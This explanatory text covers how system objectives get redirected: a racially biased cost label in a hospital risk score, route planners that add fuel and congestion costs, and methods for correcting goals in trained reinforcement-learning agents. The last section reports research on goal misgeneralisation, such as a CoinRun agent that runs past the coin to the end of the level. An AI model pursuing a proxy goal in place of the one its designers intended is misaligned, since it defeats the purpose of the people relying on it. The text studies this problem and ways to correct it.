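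The researchers shared their analysis with the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and cost, keeping the sample, inputs and training process the same. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

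This redirection needed no special fairness technique, and the researchers worked unpaid. The hard part is knowing enough medicine to build a sensible label. However, the 84% figure describes a gap in past records, and no patient had yet received care because of the new score. Some of the gap remained, perhaps because cost was still part of the index.

Only the company could make this change, because it controlled the training. Its customers could instead change how they used the score, which the study also tested. UnitedHealth publicly defended the score as only one of many pieces of information, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how the hospital used it. Obermeyer and colleagues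 compared the patients the hospital enrolled, 1.3% of the sample, with those other rules would have chosen.

| Rule for choosing patients | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
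| Worst predicted health overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Actual enrolment looks much like a random draw among patients with similar scores, and the difference in the share of Black patients was not statistically significant. Doctors' judgement did little to correct the score, though they weren't entirely free to choose, since eligibility also depended on factors such as which practice a patient attended. The third row shows that a hospital that can't change the vendor's software can still get most of the benefit of a new label if it builds its own health predictor and uses it to choose among patients with similar scores.

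### Adding data to a score with the wrong label

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) show in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding more input data can make a risk score worse when it is trained on a poor label. They use *label bias* to mean a systematic difference between the recorded label and the outcome that people care about.

The first example is about arrests, which courts use as a proxy for crime. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area, where it takes fewer offences to build up an arrest record. If the area has little effect on whether people offend, the person living there has probably committed fewer crimes than the other and will probably commit fewer in future, but is still more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model therefore improves its predictions of arrests but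 worsens its predictions of crime.

The general theorem compares two predictors trained on the same proxy. One uses a set of inputs X, and the other adds further inputs Z. Let Y be the true outcome and S the score from the predictor that uses everything. Then:

error with Z − error without Z ≥ −2 × average of Cov(S, Y | X)

The errors are mean squared errors against the true outcome. The covariance on the right is positive if, among people with the same X, those with higher scores tend to have higher true outcomes. If they tend to have lower true outcomes, the covariance is negative, so the right-hand side is positive and adding Z increases the error.

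The rule is simpler when there is one extra input and the score is linear in it. The score should omit that input if, among people who are alike in X, it goes up with the proxy but down with the true outcome, or the reverse, or if it has no correlation with the true outcome. The usual advice to include everything does hold when the proxy differs from the truth only by random noise.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. One model had 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year. It also selected more Black patients. Past spending partly reflects how easily a patient can get care, so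 using it as an input favours those who already get more care among equally ill people.

Nobody can apply the rule without knowing something about the true outcome. The hospital data included that outcome, but a developer who has it could simply train on it. For crime, the researchers had to simulate who reoffends, and whether to include neighbourhood as an input depended on their assumptions. They suggest measuring the true outcome for a small group where possible, and using that group to decide which inputs to keep.

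### Finding a bad label before using it

Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) report in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that software often predicts the wrong target. Their guide is based on work with dozens of health care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They found this problem far more often than software that had the right target but predicted it poorly for some groups. In one of their illustrations, a hospital team describes its software as a "risk engine" that finds patients who need attention, and only the developer's promotional materials reveal that it predicts the next year's costs.

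The guide recommends writing down what the software *should* predict before looking at any data, then comparing that with what it does predict. Routine accuracy checks can't reveal a mismatch because they compare predictions with the label without testing whether the label is the right thing to predict.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing candidate labels early, using a small sample. The method trains an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and then reconstruct them, on samples of increasing size from each group. It uses the shape of the learning curve to estimate how much data each group needs. If the records of Black patients labeled high-risk are harder or easier to learn than those of White patients labeled high-risk, the label is probably selecting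 different kinds of patient in each group.

They tested the method on the health care cost data with 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White, about 3% of the available data. With total cost as the label, the difference between high-risk Black and White patients was 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, meaning one group needed roughly 1.4 times as much data as the other. With chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the test supported the same label as the 2019 study. Among low-risk patients, a difference remained under every label, though it was smallest for chronic conditions.

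This would be a useful early warning, but the researchers already knew which label was biased when they ran the test. The method also can't pinpoint why two groups differ. And it only ranks the labels that someone proposes, so a developer who considers only three kinds of cost will end up with the least uneven of those three, even if a label that doesn't measure cost would be better.

### What happened to the product

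On 25 October 2019, a day after the study appeared online, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive. They told the company to show that Impact Pro was not racially discriminatory or stop using it. According to the Star Tribune, UnitedHealth replied that the researchers had confirmed the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This was true, but the researchers objected to using predicted cost as a measure of illness. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, the software was directly aligned with its maker's goal, but not with the purpose for which hospitals used it.

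Two senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, then wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth. The senators asked the companies what safeguards they had against bias, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, a statement from Wyden's office. In December, Nextgov's *Senators Want to Know How FTC, CMS Will Prevent Bias* (2019) reported that the developer was working to fix its product. A competitor, Milliman (2020), published a paper on testing its own risk models for the same problem.

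No public record shows that Optum ever put the new label into the product it sells. The best evidence comes from a February 2024 hearing, published as the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). Obermeyer testified that he had rebuilt the algorithm with the company's technical teams, but that it was "not totally clear" whether the company was still selling the original version. He added that none of the companies with such algorithms had publicly disavowed them. In his written testimony, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He didn't list them, so outsiders can't check the claim product by product.

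Many vendors of cost predictors call the output "risk" or "health needs", so a hospital can't easily tell what its software predicts. Obermeyer asked Congress to make developers state plainly what their software predicts, and to have outsiders test it on new data. Neither step would require a vendor to reveal how its model works. The vendor would still decide whether to change the label, subject to any approval the law requires for changes to medical software.

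New York's regulators don't appear to have published any outcome of their 2019 inquiry. In July 2024, the state's financial regulator issued guidance on AI that requires insurers to test their systems for unfair discrimination and, if they find a disproportionate effect, look for a less biased alternative, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. But the guidance covers underwriting and pricing (Gaul and Potesky, 2024, *What's In NYDFS Guidance On Use Of AI In Insurance*), not how a hospital chooses patients for extra care.

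Some health programmes use other labels. The Hilltop Institute's *Hilltop Prediction Models Specifications and Codebook* (2026) describes the models behind a primary care programme in Maryland. One model takes its label from federal indicators that count hospital stays which good outpatient care can often prevent, much like the avoidable costs in the 2019 study. Even where cost is the right label, as in payment, missing care can distort it. A memo from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, describes payment models recalibrated partly because the old ones might predict too little spending for people who rarely see a doctor. These people may have "pent-up demand", and their costs rise once they can get care.

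## Route planners that came to count fuel as well as time

A route planner's goal is set by the weight it gives each stretch of road, whereas the hospital score's goal was set by the label in its training data. An operator can therefore redirect the planner by adding another term to that weight, as Google did with fuel in 2021. That change was fairly easy because saving fuel also benefits the driver. Adding terms for traffic jams and harm to residential streets has been much harder.

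A planner stores the road network as a graph, a set of points joined by links. The map of Washington State used in *Why is My Route Different Today?* (2025) has 7.4 million points, each a stretch of road, and 15.4 million links, each a permitted move from one stretch to another, such as a left turn. Each stretch is assigned a number, usually the predicted time to drive it, and the planner searches for the route with the lowest total.

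There are too many routes to compare one by one. The standard method, Dijkstra's algorithm, starts at the driver's location and keeps extending the partial route with the lowest total so far, whether the total measures time or fuel. The search can stop once the route with the lowest total ends at the destination, because every other partial route already has at least as high a total, and adding more road can't lower it. A variant called A* adds an optimistic estimate of the time or fuel still needed, so it avoids exploring many roads that lead the wrong way. Waze uses A*, according to Matthieu Casanova, a volunteer editor of its map, in AlgorithmWatch's *Automated navigation systems are still wreaking havoc on small towns’ streets*.

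Neither method depends on which quantity it minimizes. If engineers replace minutes with litres, the same search finds the route that burns the least fuel.

### How one driver's fastest route slows the others

In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou described a problem that is now usually stated with two roads between the same two places. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, so it takes a full hour only when everyone is on it. Because the narrow road is never slower than the wide one, all the drivers choose it, and their trip takes an hour.

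| Share on the narrow road | Narrow road, minutes | Wide road, minutes | Average, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 54 | 60 | 54.6 |
| 75% | 45 | 60 | 48.8 |
| **50%** | **30** | **60** | **45** |
| 25% | 15 | 60 | 48.8 |

An even split reduces the average trip to 0.75 hours, so trips take a third longer than necessary when every driver picks the route that is fastest for them. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech cite a theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos that this is the largest possible increase in any network where each road's travel time rises linearly with its traffic. The increase can be larger if travel times rise more steeply.

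With 1,000 drivers, each one on the narrow road adds 3.6 seconds to everyone else's trip there. If 500 people are already on the road, one more driver delays them by a total of 30 minutes and has no reason to consider that delay. Congestion is therefore an externality, even though the people who suffer it also cause it.

A toll can correct this by charging each driver for the delay they cause others, which totals x hours when a share x of drivers use the narrow road. Taking that road then means x hours of driving plus a toll worth x hours, equivalent to 2x hours in all. Drivers keep choosing it until 2x equals the one hour that the wide road takes, which happens when x is one half.

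With the toll, drivers on the wide road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road drive for 30 minutes and pay a toll worth another 30 minutes of their time. The whole gain, an average of 15 minutes per driver, becomes toll revenue, so drivers benefit only if the money comes back to them in some form. *Spatio-temporal Road Charge*, a University of California policy brief, presents a road charge as a possible remedy for congestion on local streets.

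A navigation app could produce the same split without charging anybody by adding 30 imaginary minutes to the narrow road in its calculations. But half of its users would then spend an hour on a trip that takes 30 minutes by the other road, and a rival app would show them the quicker road. In *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) assume that commercial services optimise each request separately for a similar reason, which is that the services can't make drivers comply or predict whether they will.

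Showing drivers a shortcut can even slow everyone down. In an example that the mathematician Dietrich Braess published in 1968, two routes each combine a road that takes one hour with a road that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly and take an hour and a half. If a new link lets them go instantly from one x-hour road to the other, they all use both of those roads and take two hours. An app that reveals a little-known link to everyone could have the same effect as building a new one.

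### Traffic on residential streets

ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse* reports a test in Fremont, California, in which Google Maps offered commuters a route off the freeway and through the city that cut a 32-minute drive to 28 minutes. Fremont put up no-turn signs and more stop signs, but the apps sent drivers through other neighbourhoods instead. The city's engineers then made the red lights longer on parts of one boulevard during the afternoon commute.

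A town can't edit a route planner's cost function, but it can slow traffic on its own streets and wait for the planner to pick up the longer travel times. Speed bumps work this way, as Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* points out, and so do the 30 km/h limits that French towns often use. The drawback is that residents have to drive on the slower streets too.

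Leonia, New Jersey, went further. In January 2018, *Flooded With Navigation App Users, a Town Closes Its Streets* (Rojc, 2018) reported that some residents couldn't get out of their driveways and that the borough was shutting out non-local drivers. It closed 60 streets to them at rush hour. By April the streets were calmer, according to *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018), but small businesses complained that they were losing customers.

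It is hard to say how much of this traffic the apps caused. The NZ Herald reported 45,000 more cars a day on some residential streets in Brookhaven, Georgia, but population growth was also overwhelming the main intersections nearby. City councilman Bates Mattison said the apps hadn't created the traffic but had given drivers options they wouldn't have known about. In WGBH's *The Road Less Traveled Not Since Waze Came to Los Angeles* (2016), a spokesman for Los Angeles's transport department declined to name any single cause.

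In simulations, navigation services have both cut and raised emissions. *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google researchers, estimated that using Google Maps in Salt Lake City cut users' travel time by 6.5% and their carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7% on average. Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome with between none and all of the drivers following a navigation service. In heavy traffic, emissions fell when few drivers used a service, but the benefit often shrank or reversed as more did. When all drivers in Milan used Google Maps, emissions fell by about a fifth. In Rome, once enough drivers followed a service, emissions rose above the level with no navigation, by 2.2% with Google Maps and 9.1% with Bing Maps.

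The services in this simulation moved traffic towards large roads. In Florence, the share of emissions on highways and main arteries rose from 18% to 36%. This doesn't refute the towns' complaints, because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic, which left out sudden diversions around jams. The mayor of Tremuson, a French town of fewer than 2,200 people, complains of such diversions in AlgorithmWatch's article. When the nearby expressway slows down, the apps send cars and lorries through the town centre.

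Some companies accept corrections from towns. Fremont joined a data exchange with Waze and told it about a new sign, and Waze soon stopped sending drivers that way. KALW (2017) reported that Google Maps took more than three months to register the same sign, although Google owns Waze. When the mayor of Rungis, near Paris, called a Waze volunteer about a crossroads that jammed every morning, they found that Waze's map had some streets in the wrong categories and did not account for a new bypass. Six months after the cooperation began, some residents and retailers saw an improvement and others saw none. Tremuson's town hall tried to contact some of the apps without success.

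A French decree of August 2022 is meant to spare towns these separate negotiations. Authorities can mark in a national map database which secondary roads should not take overflow traffic, and any navigation company can look this up. Route planners had lacked this information, but in 2023 it was too early to tell whether it would change their routes.

### Adding fuel to the cost

Google approached the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory for help with greener routes, according to NREL (2021), and launched the feature in the United States in October 2021. *How Google Is Trying to Make Google Maps the Next-Generation Navigation App* (autoevolution) describes the two main parts of the fuel prediction. A vehicle simulator called FASTSim estimates how efficiently different engines run on different types of road. A model called RouteE uses such estimates to predict the fuel a vehicle will need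 on each candidate route in current traffic.

Google's help page lists hill steepness and the average consumption of vehicles in the region among the inputs. Drivers can choose an engine type, and Google assumes petrol if they don't. They can also switch off the preference for fuel-efficient routes.

Sources differ on when Google Maps defaults to the most fuel-efficient route. When Google announced the feature, RAC's *Google Maps will steer drivers through most eco-friendly routes* reported that the greener route would come up automatically if its arrival time was "roughly the same" as the fastest route's. Otherwise drivers would compare the two and choose. *Google Maps Feature Identifies Most Fuel-Efficient Routes* (Ionescu, 2023) cites a stricter rule from The Verge, under which Google Maps defaults to the most efficient route if it is also the fastest.

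The stricter rule wouldn't change the default route, because a planner that considered only time would have offered the same one. Any fuel savings would have to come from drivers who deliberately picked a slower route. Under the looser rule, the app saves fuel even when drivers accept the first route it shows. For outside developers, Google Maps Platform provides a default route that ignores fuel and, if they enable the option, an eco-friendly route alongside it.

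To see what a weight on fuel does, take one route of 30 minutes and 2.0 litres and another of 32 minutes and 1.6 litres. A planner that counts both could use this cost:

cost = minutes + w × litres

The weight w is the number of minutes counted as equal to one litre of fuel. The greener route takes two more minutes and saves 0.4 litres, so the two routes break even when 0.4w = 2, or w = 5 minutes per litre.

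| Minutes per litre | Cost of the quicker route | Cost of the greener route | Planner picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 32 | Quicker |
| 2 | 34 | 35.2 | Quicker |
| 5 | 40 | 40 | Either |
| 10 | 50 | 48 | Greener |

If fuel costs $1 a litre, the break-even weight suits a driver who values time at $12 an hour. A driver who values it at $15 an hour would count a litre as 4 minutes and take the quicker route. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, which harms people outside the car. If the planner counted that harm at $200 a tonne, each litre would cost another 46 cents, the weight would rise to 5.8 minutes, and the planner would pick the greener route for the second driver.

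Requiring "roughly the same arrival time" limits the delay without weighing it against the fuel saved. A planner that allows three extra minutes will accept a two-minute delay whether it saves 0.4 litres or a spoonful. But drivers know they won't lose more than three minutes, which makes the rule easier to accept.

### Google's estimates of emissions saved

Google estimated in 2023 that the feature had prevented 1.2 million tonnes of carbon emissions since its launch. The estimate for 2024 alone was more than 2.7 million tonnes, equal to the yearly emissions of about 630,000 petrol cars, according to heise online's *Google Maps with new functions for more sustainable traffic*. ESG News' *Google Maps Expands Sustainable Travel Features Across Europe* reports that 500 million trips a month use the feature. If that rate held throughout 2024, the average saving was about 0.45 kg per trip, or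 a fifth of a litre of petrol.

Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) puts the 2025 reductions from nine products at 41 million tonnes. That total also includes products such as thermostats and solar planning, so it can't be compared with the earlier routing figures.

According to Green Car Reports, Google made its 2023 estimate by comparing the fuel users probably burned on their routes with the fuel they would have burned on the fastest routes. This credits the feature with savings from drivers who would have taken the efficient route anyway. Both fuel figures are also predictions. *Is That Route Really the Most Fuel-Efficient?*, a transport policy brief, reports initial tests suggesting that Google's recommendations may not account for speed changes in congested traffic, which matter when a driver chooses between a jammed highway and a clear one.

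*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) cites research suggesting that sustainable routing might cut fuel consumption by about 5%. *A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (2024) compared the shortest, fastest and most efficient routes for 44,794 trips and found that the most efficient route doesn't always save much.

The larger gap is that comparing separate trips ignores how drivers affect each other. An efficient route may stop being efficient if thousands of drivers take it. Cornacchia and colleagues couldn't test Google's fuel-efficient routes, but they tested TomTom's and found that emissions followed much the same pattern as with ordinary navigation.

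### Why fuel was easier to add than congestion

Fuel use is a physical quantity that engineers can predict fairly well for one car on one route. When arrival times are similar, taking the route that uses less fuel adds a couple of minutes at most and often saves the driver money. The public gets lower emissions without anyone giving up much, so Google could improve social alignment while still giving its users what they wanted.

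Reducing congestion lacks most of these advantages. The delay that one car causes depends on how many others are on the road, so the planner has to predict how traffic will respond to its own advice. The benefit also goes mostly to other drivers, some of whom use a competitor's app.

Harm to a neighbourhood is even harder to account for, because it has no obvious unit. Someone would have to decide how many minutes of a commuter's time a quiet street is worth, and residents and commuters won't agree. The map may also lack the relevant facts. Camille Combe, who co-wrote a report on urban congestion, told AlgorithmWatch that Waze doesn't distinguish streets leading to schools or hospitals from ordinary urban streets. A planner that keeps cars out of one town may send them to the next, which is why some French municipalities hesitate to change their traffic plans.

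### Steering some drivers away from the worst roads

Google has tested a planner that counts congestion. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google chose roughly 100 often-congested road segments in each of 10 large US cities. It added a penalty to those segments in Google Maps' route calculations. The penalty worked like Pigou's toll, except that drivers paid nothing. It made the app prefer other routes with similar travel times and similar types of road.

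Google switched the change on and off for whole cities on alternating days over six months. Giving the new routes to randomly chosen drivers would have made the comparison less accurate, because the other drivers would also have benefited from the emptier roads.

The change altered under 2% of trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of around 2%, and fuel consumption rates there fell by 0.5% to 1%. Across all the affected segments, including those that received the diverted cars, speeds rose by about 0.35%, or 0.5% at the busiest times. On a 30-minute trip, 0.35% is about six seconds, which no driver would notice. Arora and Kreidieh estimate that the change could still save thousands of tonnes of emissions per city per year.

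Pigou's example shows why moving so few drivers can help. Moving the first tenth of them to the wide road cuts the average trip by 5.4 minutes, over a third of the possible gain, and those who move still take an hour, as before. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas* (2016), Çolak, Lima and González modelled central routing with different degrees of concern for the common good, and similarly found that moderate concern was enough to save a significant amount of collective travel time.

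Diverting drivers helps only when the usual road is congested enough. In the simulation from *Routing Around the Queue* (2026), the bypass was always 6% longer than the direct road. In light traffic, diverting cars onto the bypass made no clear difference. In heavy traffic, queues lengthened the direct trip from 161 seconds to 339, and diverting cars measurably helped the whole fleet. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) coordinated many vehicles at once on a simulated New York road network. Its traffic maps show less crowding at the hotspots than when Dijkstra's algorithm chose the routes.

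Google's experiment is better evidence than either simulation because it used real drivers, who could ignore the advice. However, it only suggested alternatives that took about as long, so it didn't test how many people would accept a much slower trip for the sake of others. *Congestion Reduction via Personalized Incentives* (Ghafelebashi, Razaviyayn and Dessouky, 2022) proposes paying drivers to take other routes, with offers tailored to each person's preferences. It reports up to 11% less congestion in its experiments, though somebody would have to fund the payments.

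Arora and Kreidieh also report their results in terms of speed, travel time and fuel. In Atlanta, the new routes moved cars off the central highway and onto many roads around the edge of the region, each of which got slightly more traffic. Traffic flowed better overall, but those measures can't show whether people living beside the busier roads were worse off.

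## Changing the goal of a trained game-playing agent

Google's engineers could add a penalty to Google Maps because a route planner ranks routes with a formula that people can read and edit. An agent trained by reinforcement learning has no such formula, and its goal, if it has one, is somewhere in a neural network that nobody wrote by hand.

A game-playing agent of this kind is a network that takes the screen image as input and outputs a probability for each possible move. During training, the agent plays, a separate program awards points, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make moves that led to more points more likely. Researchers call the resulting way of choosing moves a *policy*. After training, the agent can play without the program that awarded the points.

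After training, the agent consists of a few million numbers. The reward shaped them, but they don't include a copy of it, and no line of code specifies a goal. Different goals can also lead to the same moves in every training level. Those moves earn the same reward whichever goal produced them, so nothing in training favours the goal the designers intended.

### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded.

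Their main example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin, which is worth 10 points and is the only thing that earns points. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

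The designers rewarded exactly what they wanted throughout, unlike the designers of the social media feed, who left well-being out of the objective. But "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same points in every training level.

The network may have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", since both fit the training levels equally well. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept moving right. The network also has a second output, the *critic*, which estimates future reward and guides training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The two outputs had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

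Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A crude program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may just reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Other games gave similar results. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. They trained another agent in mazes where keys were scarce, and rewarded it only for opening chests. When keys were plentiful, it detoured to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

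### Correcting the goal during training

The obvious remedy is to train the agent on some levels where the two goals lead to different moves. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

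Some other games need a larger share of training levels that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested three maze games. With ordinary training, the wrong goal persisted in two of them until about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough.

A few such levels may not help. Suppose the reward is a piece of cheese that is away from its usual corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the available reward. If training stops when the agent is within 1% of the best possible score, the agent can still have the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this.

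The proposed remedy is to keep training the agent on the levels with the highest *regret*, the gap between its score and the best possible score. An agent that ignores misplaced cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is misplaced, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the experiments, the strongest version worked even when the goals called for different behavior in only one level in 100,000. But it used the exact best score for every level, which is rarely available outside a toy game. In the game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that score.

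Armstrong and colleagues needed much less information. Their agent explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and produced two candidate goals. A person could then pick the right one by comparing two pictures. After a little more training on that goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two goals, with no human help, got it in 65.42%. The approach is appealing, but the algorithm is a proprietary product of the researchers' company, Aligned AI, and the result covers only one game.

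### Moving the target inside a maze network

All of these methods involve further training. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, instead tried to find the goal inside a network that was already trained and move it. They used a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top-right five-by-five squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

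The researchers examined 5,239 runs in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances were enough to predict the outcome 82.4% of the time, so the choice between the two goals wasn't random. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. Although the mouse can't walk through walls, this distance helped predict the outcome even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps.

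They then looked at the network's *activations*, the intermediate numbers it calculates for each picture, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations, which makes 32,768 activations in all. The researchers looked through these channels and found 11 with high values where the cheese was.

To check that these channels influenced the mouse's moves, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore convey mostly, but not only, where the cheese is.

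Finally, the researchers chose a new target and, without any retraining, set one of 32,768 activations to +5.5, at the matching point in one channel. The mouse often walked towards the target and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted every square in turn. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct move at each step of the shortest path. In 13 by 13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These figures are per-move averages, not rates of reaching the target. If each move on a ten-step path has a probability of 0.647, the mouse has a 1.3% chance of walking the whole path without a wrong move, and at 0.695 it has a 2.6% chance, though it can still reach the target after a detour.

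The edits worked best for targets near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top right corner. They were less effective for targets farther from that route and in larger mazes. Moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

The researchers also tried to weaken or strengthen a goal. They recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, then subtracted the difference while the mouse was moving. This made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the difference had no effect. With a similar edit for the top right corner, adding the difference made the mouse more drawn to the corner, while subtracting it had no effect. Anyone hoping to use such edits to adjust the strength of a goal would have to test both directions.

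The experiment shows that people can sometimes change a trained network's goal without understanding how most of the network works. However, the network already represented a target location, and the edit only changed which location that was. Editing those 11 channels could not make the mouse avoid a sleeping cat, because they don't represent cats.

### Agents built to take new weights

Engineers can avoid this search if they keep an agent's goal separate from its skills from the start. One way is to use *successor features*, which *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) developed from an idea of the neuroscientist Peter Dayan. The agent doesn't learn to predict one total reward. It learns to predict separate totals for several features, which are things that engineers can count. The value of an action is then:

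value = ψ(s, a) · w = ψ₁w₁ + ψ₂w₂ + …

Here ψ(s, a) lists the feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy, with later events counting for less. The weights w specify how much each feature matters, and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) describes them as preferences.

Suppose a delivery robot counts parcels delivered and vases broken. Action one leads to 10 delivered parcels and 4 broken vases, and action two leads to 8 delivered parcels and no broken vases.

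| Weights (parcels, vases) | Value of action one (10, 4) | Value of action two (8, 0) | Robot picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 8 | One |
| (1, −0.5) | 8 | 8 | Either |
| (1, −1) | 6 | 8 | Two |

Changing one weight from 0 to −1 immediately changes the robot's choice, without further training. X's ranking score has the same form, but it weights predicted likes and replies instead of parcels and vases.

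But the totals depend on what the robot does next. If it learned its policy when vases didn't matter, the 4 breakages may come from careless driving later. A more careful robot might have delivered all 10 parcels and broken nothing. The new weights can be used to choose between the predicted outcomes, but those include only outcomes that a learned policy would produce.

Storing several policies helps because a robot with a fast policy and a careful one can work out the value of each action under both and take the one with the highest value. The 2016 paper calls this *generalised policy improvement*. It proves that, if the predictions are exact, the combined policy does at least as well as every stored one. The combined policy may still do worse than one trained on the new weights.

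A harm that the agent never recorded is a bigger problem, because no change of weights can make the agent avoid it. Suppose action three also delivers 8 parcels and breaks no vases, but takes the robot across a neighbour's flowerbed. Its totals are (8, 0), the same as action two's, so the two actions have the same value whatever the weights are. To protect the flowers, engineers would have to add flowerbed damage as a feature, collect experience of it and train the predictions again. Unlike successor features, a side-effect penalty might discourage the damage without anyone having to specify it.

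*Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) states the underlying assumption that the agent can observe the features during training. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2019) relaxes a related assumption by proving performance guarantees for some tasks that the features can't fully express. These guarantees limit how badly the agent can do on the new task, but they don't help it distinguish two actions with the same feature totals.

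### Giving a humanoid robot a new reward

Choosing features by hand is laborious, so researchers have tried to make agents learn them. In *zero-shot reinforcement learning*, an agent first explores without any reward. Engineers then give it a reward, which it has to pursue without further training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) uses the term *behavioural foundation model* for an agent that can do this for many rewards, though only in the one environment it trained for.

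In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) did this with a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. They trained one policy in simulation, using recordings of human movement to keep the robot's motion natural. To give the policy a new task, an engineer writes a reward, such as points for keeping the hips low. A program scores a sample of stored situations with that reward, multiplies each situation's learned features by its score, and averages the results. The resulting list of numbers serves as the weights w, and the network takes it as an extra input.

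The real robot sat, crouched, raised its arms and walked at set speeds in response to such rewards. Adding two rewards together made it walk backwards with its arms up. When the researchers attached a 4 kg weight to its body, it lost its balance while standing on one leg and hit something within five seconds. They then searched for a better list of numbers without changing the network, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds.

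Rewards were the least reliable way of instructing it. In simulation, the version built for the real robot scored about 26% lower than an idealised version with perfect information on reward tasks, and 2% lower when copying a movement. A few attempts went very badly for one of the two rewards the researchers examined closely. The range of behaviour also depends on the recorded movements.

The robot's training data describes its own height, pose and speed. Engineers can write a reward for crouching but not for avoiding a vase, because the robot's features contain no information about vases. They no longer have to list the features, but they still decide what the system can observe.

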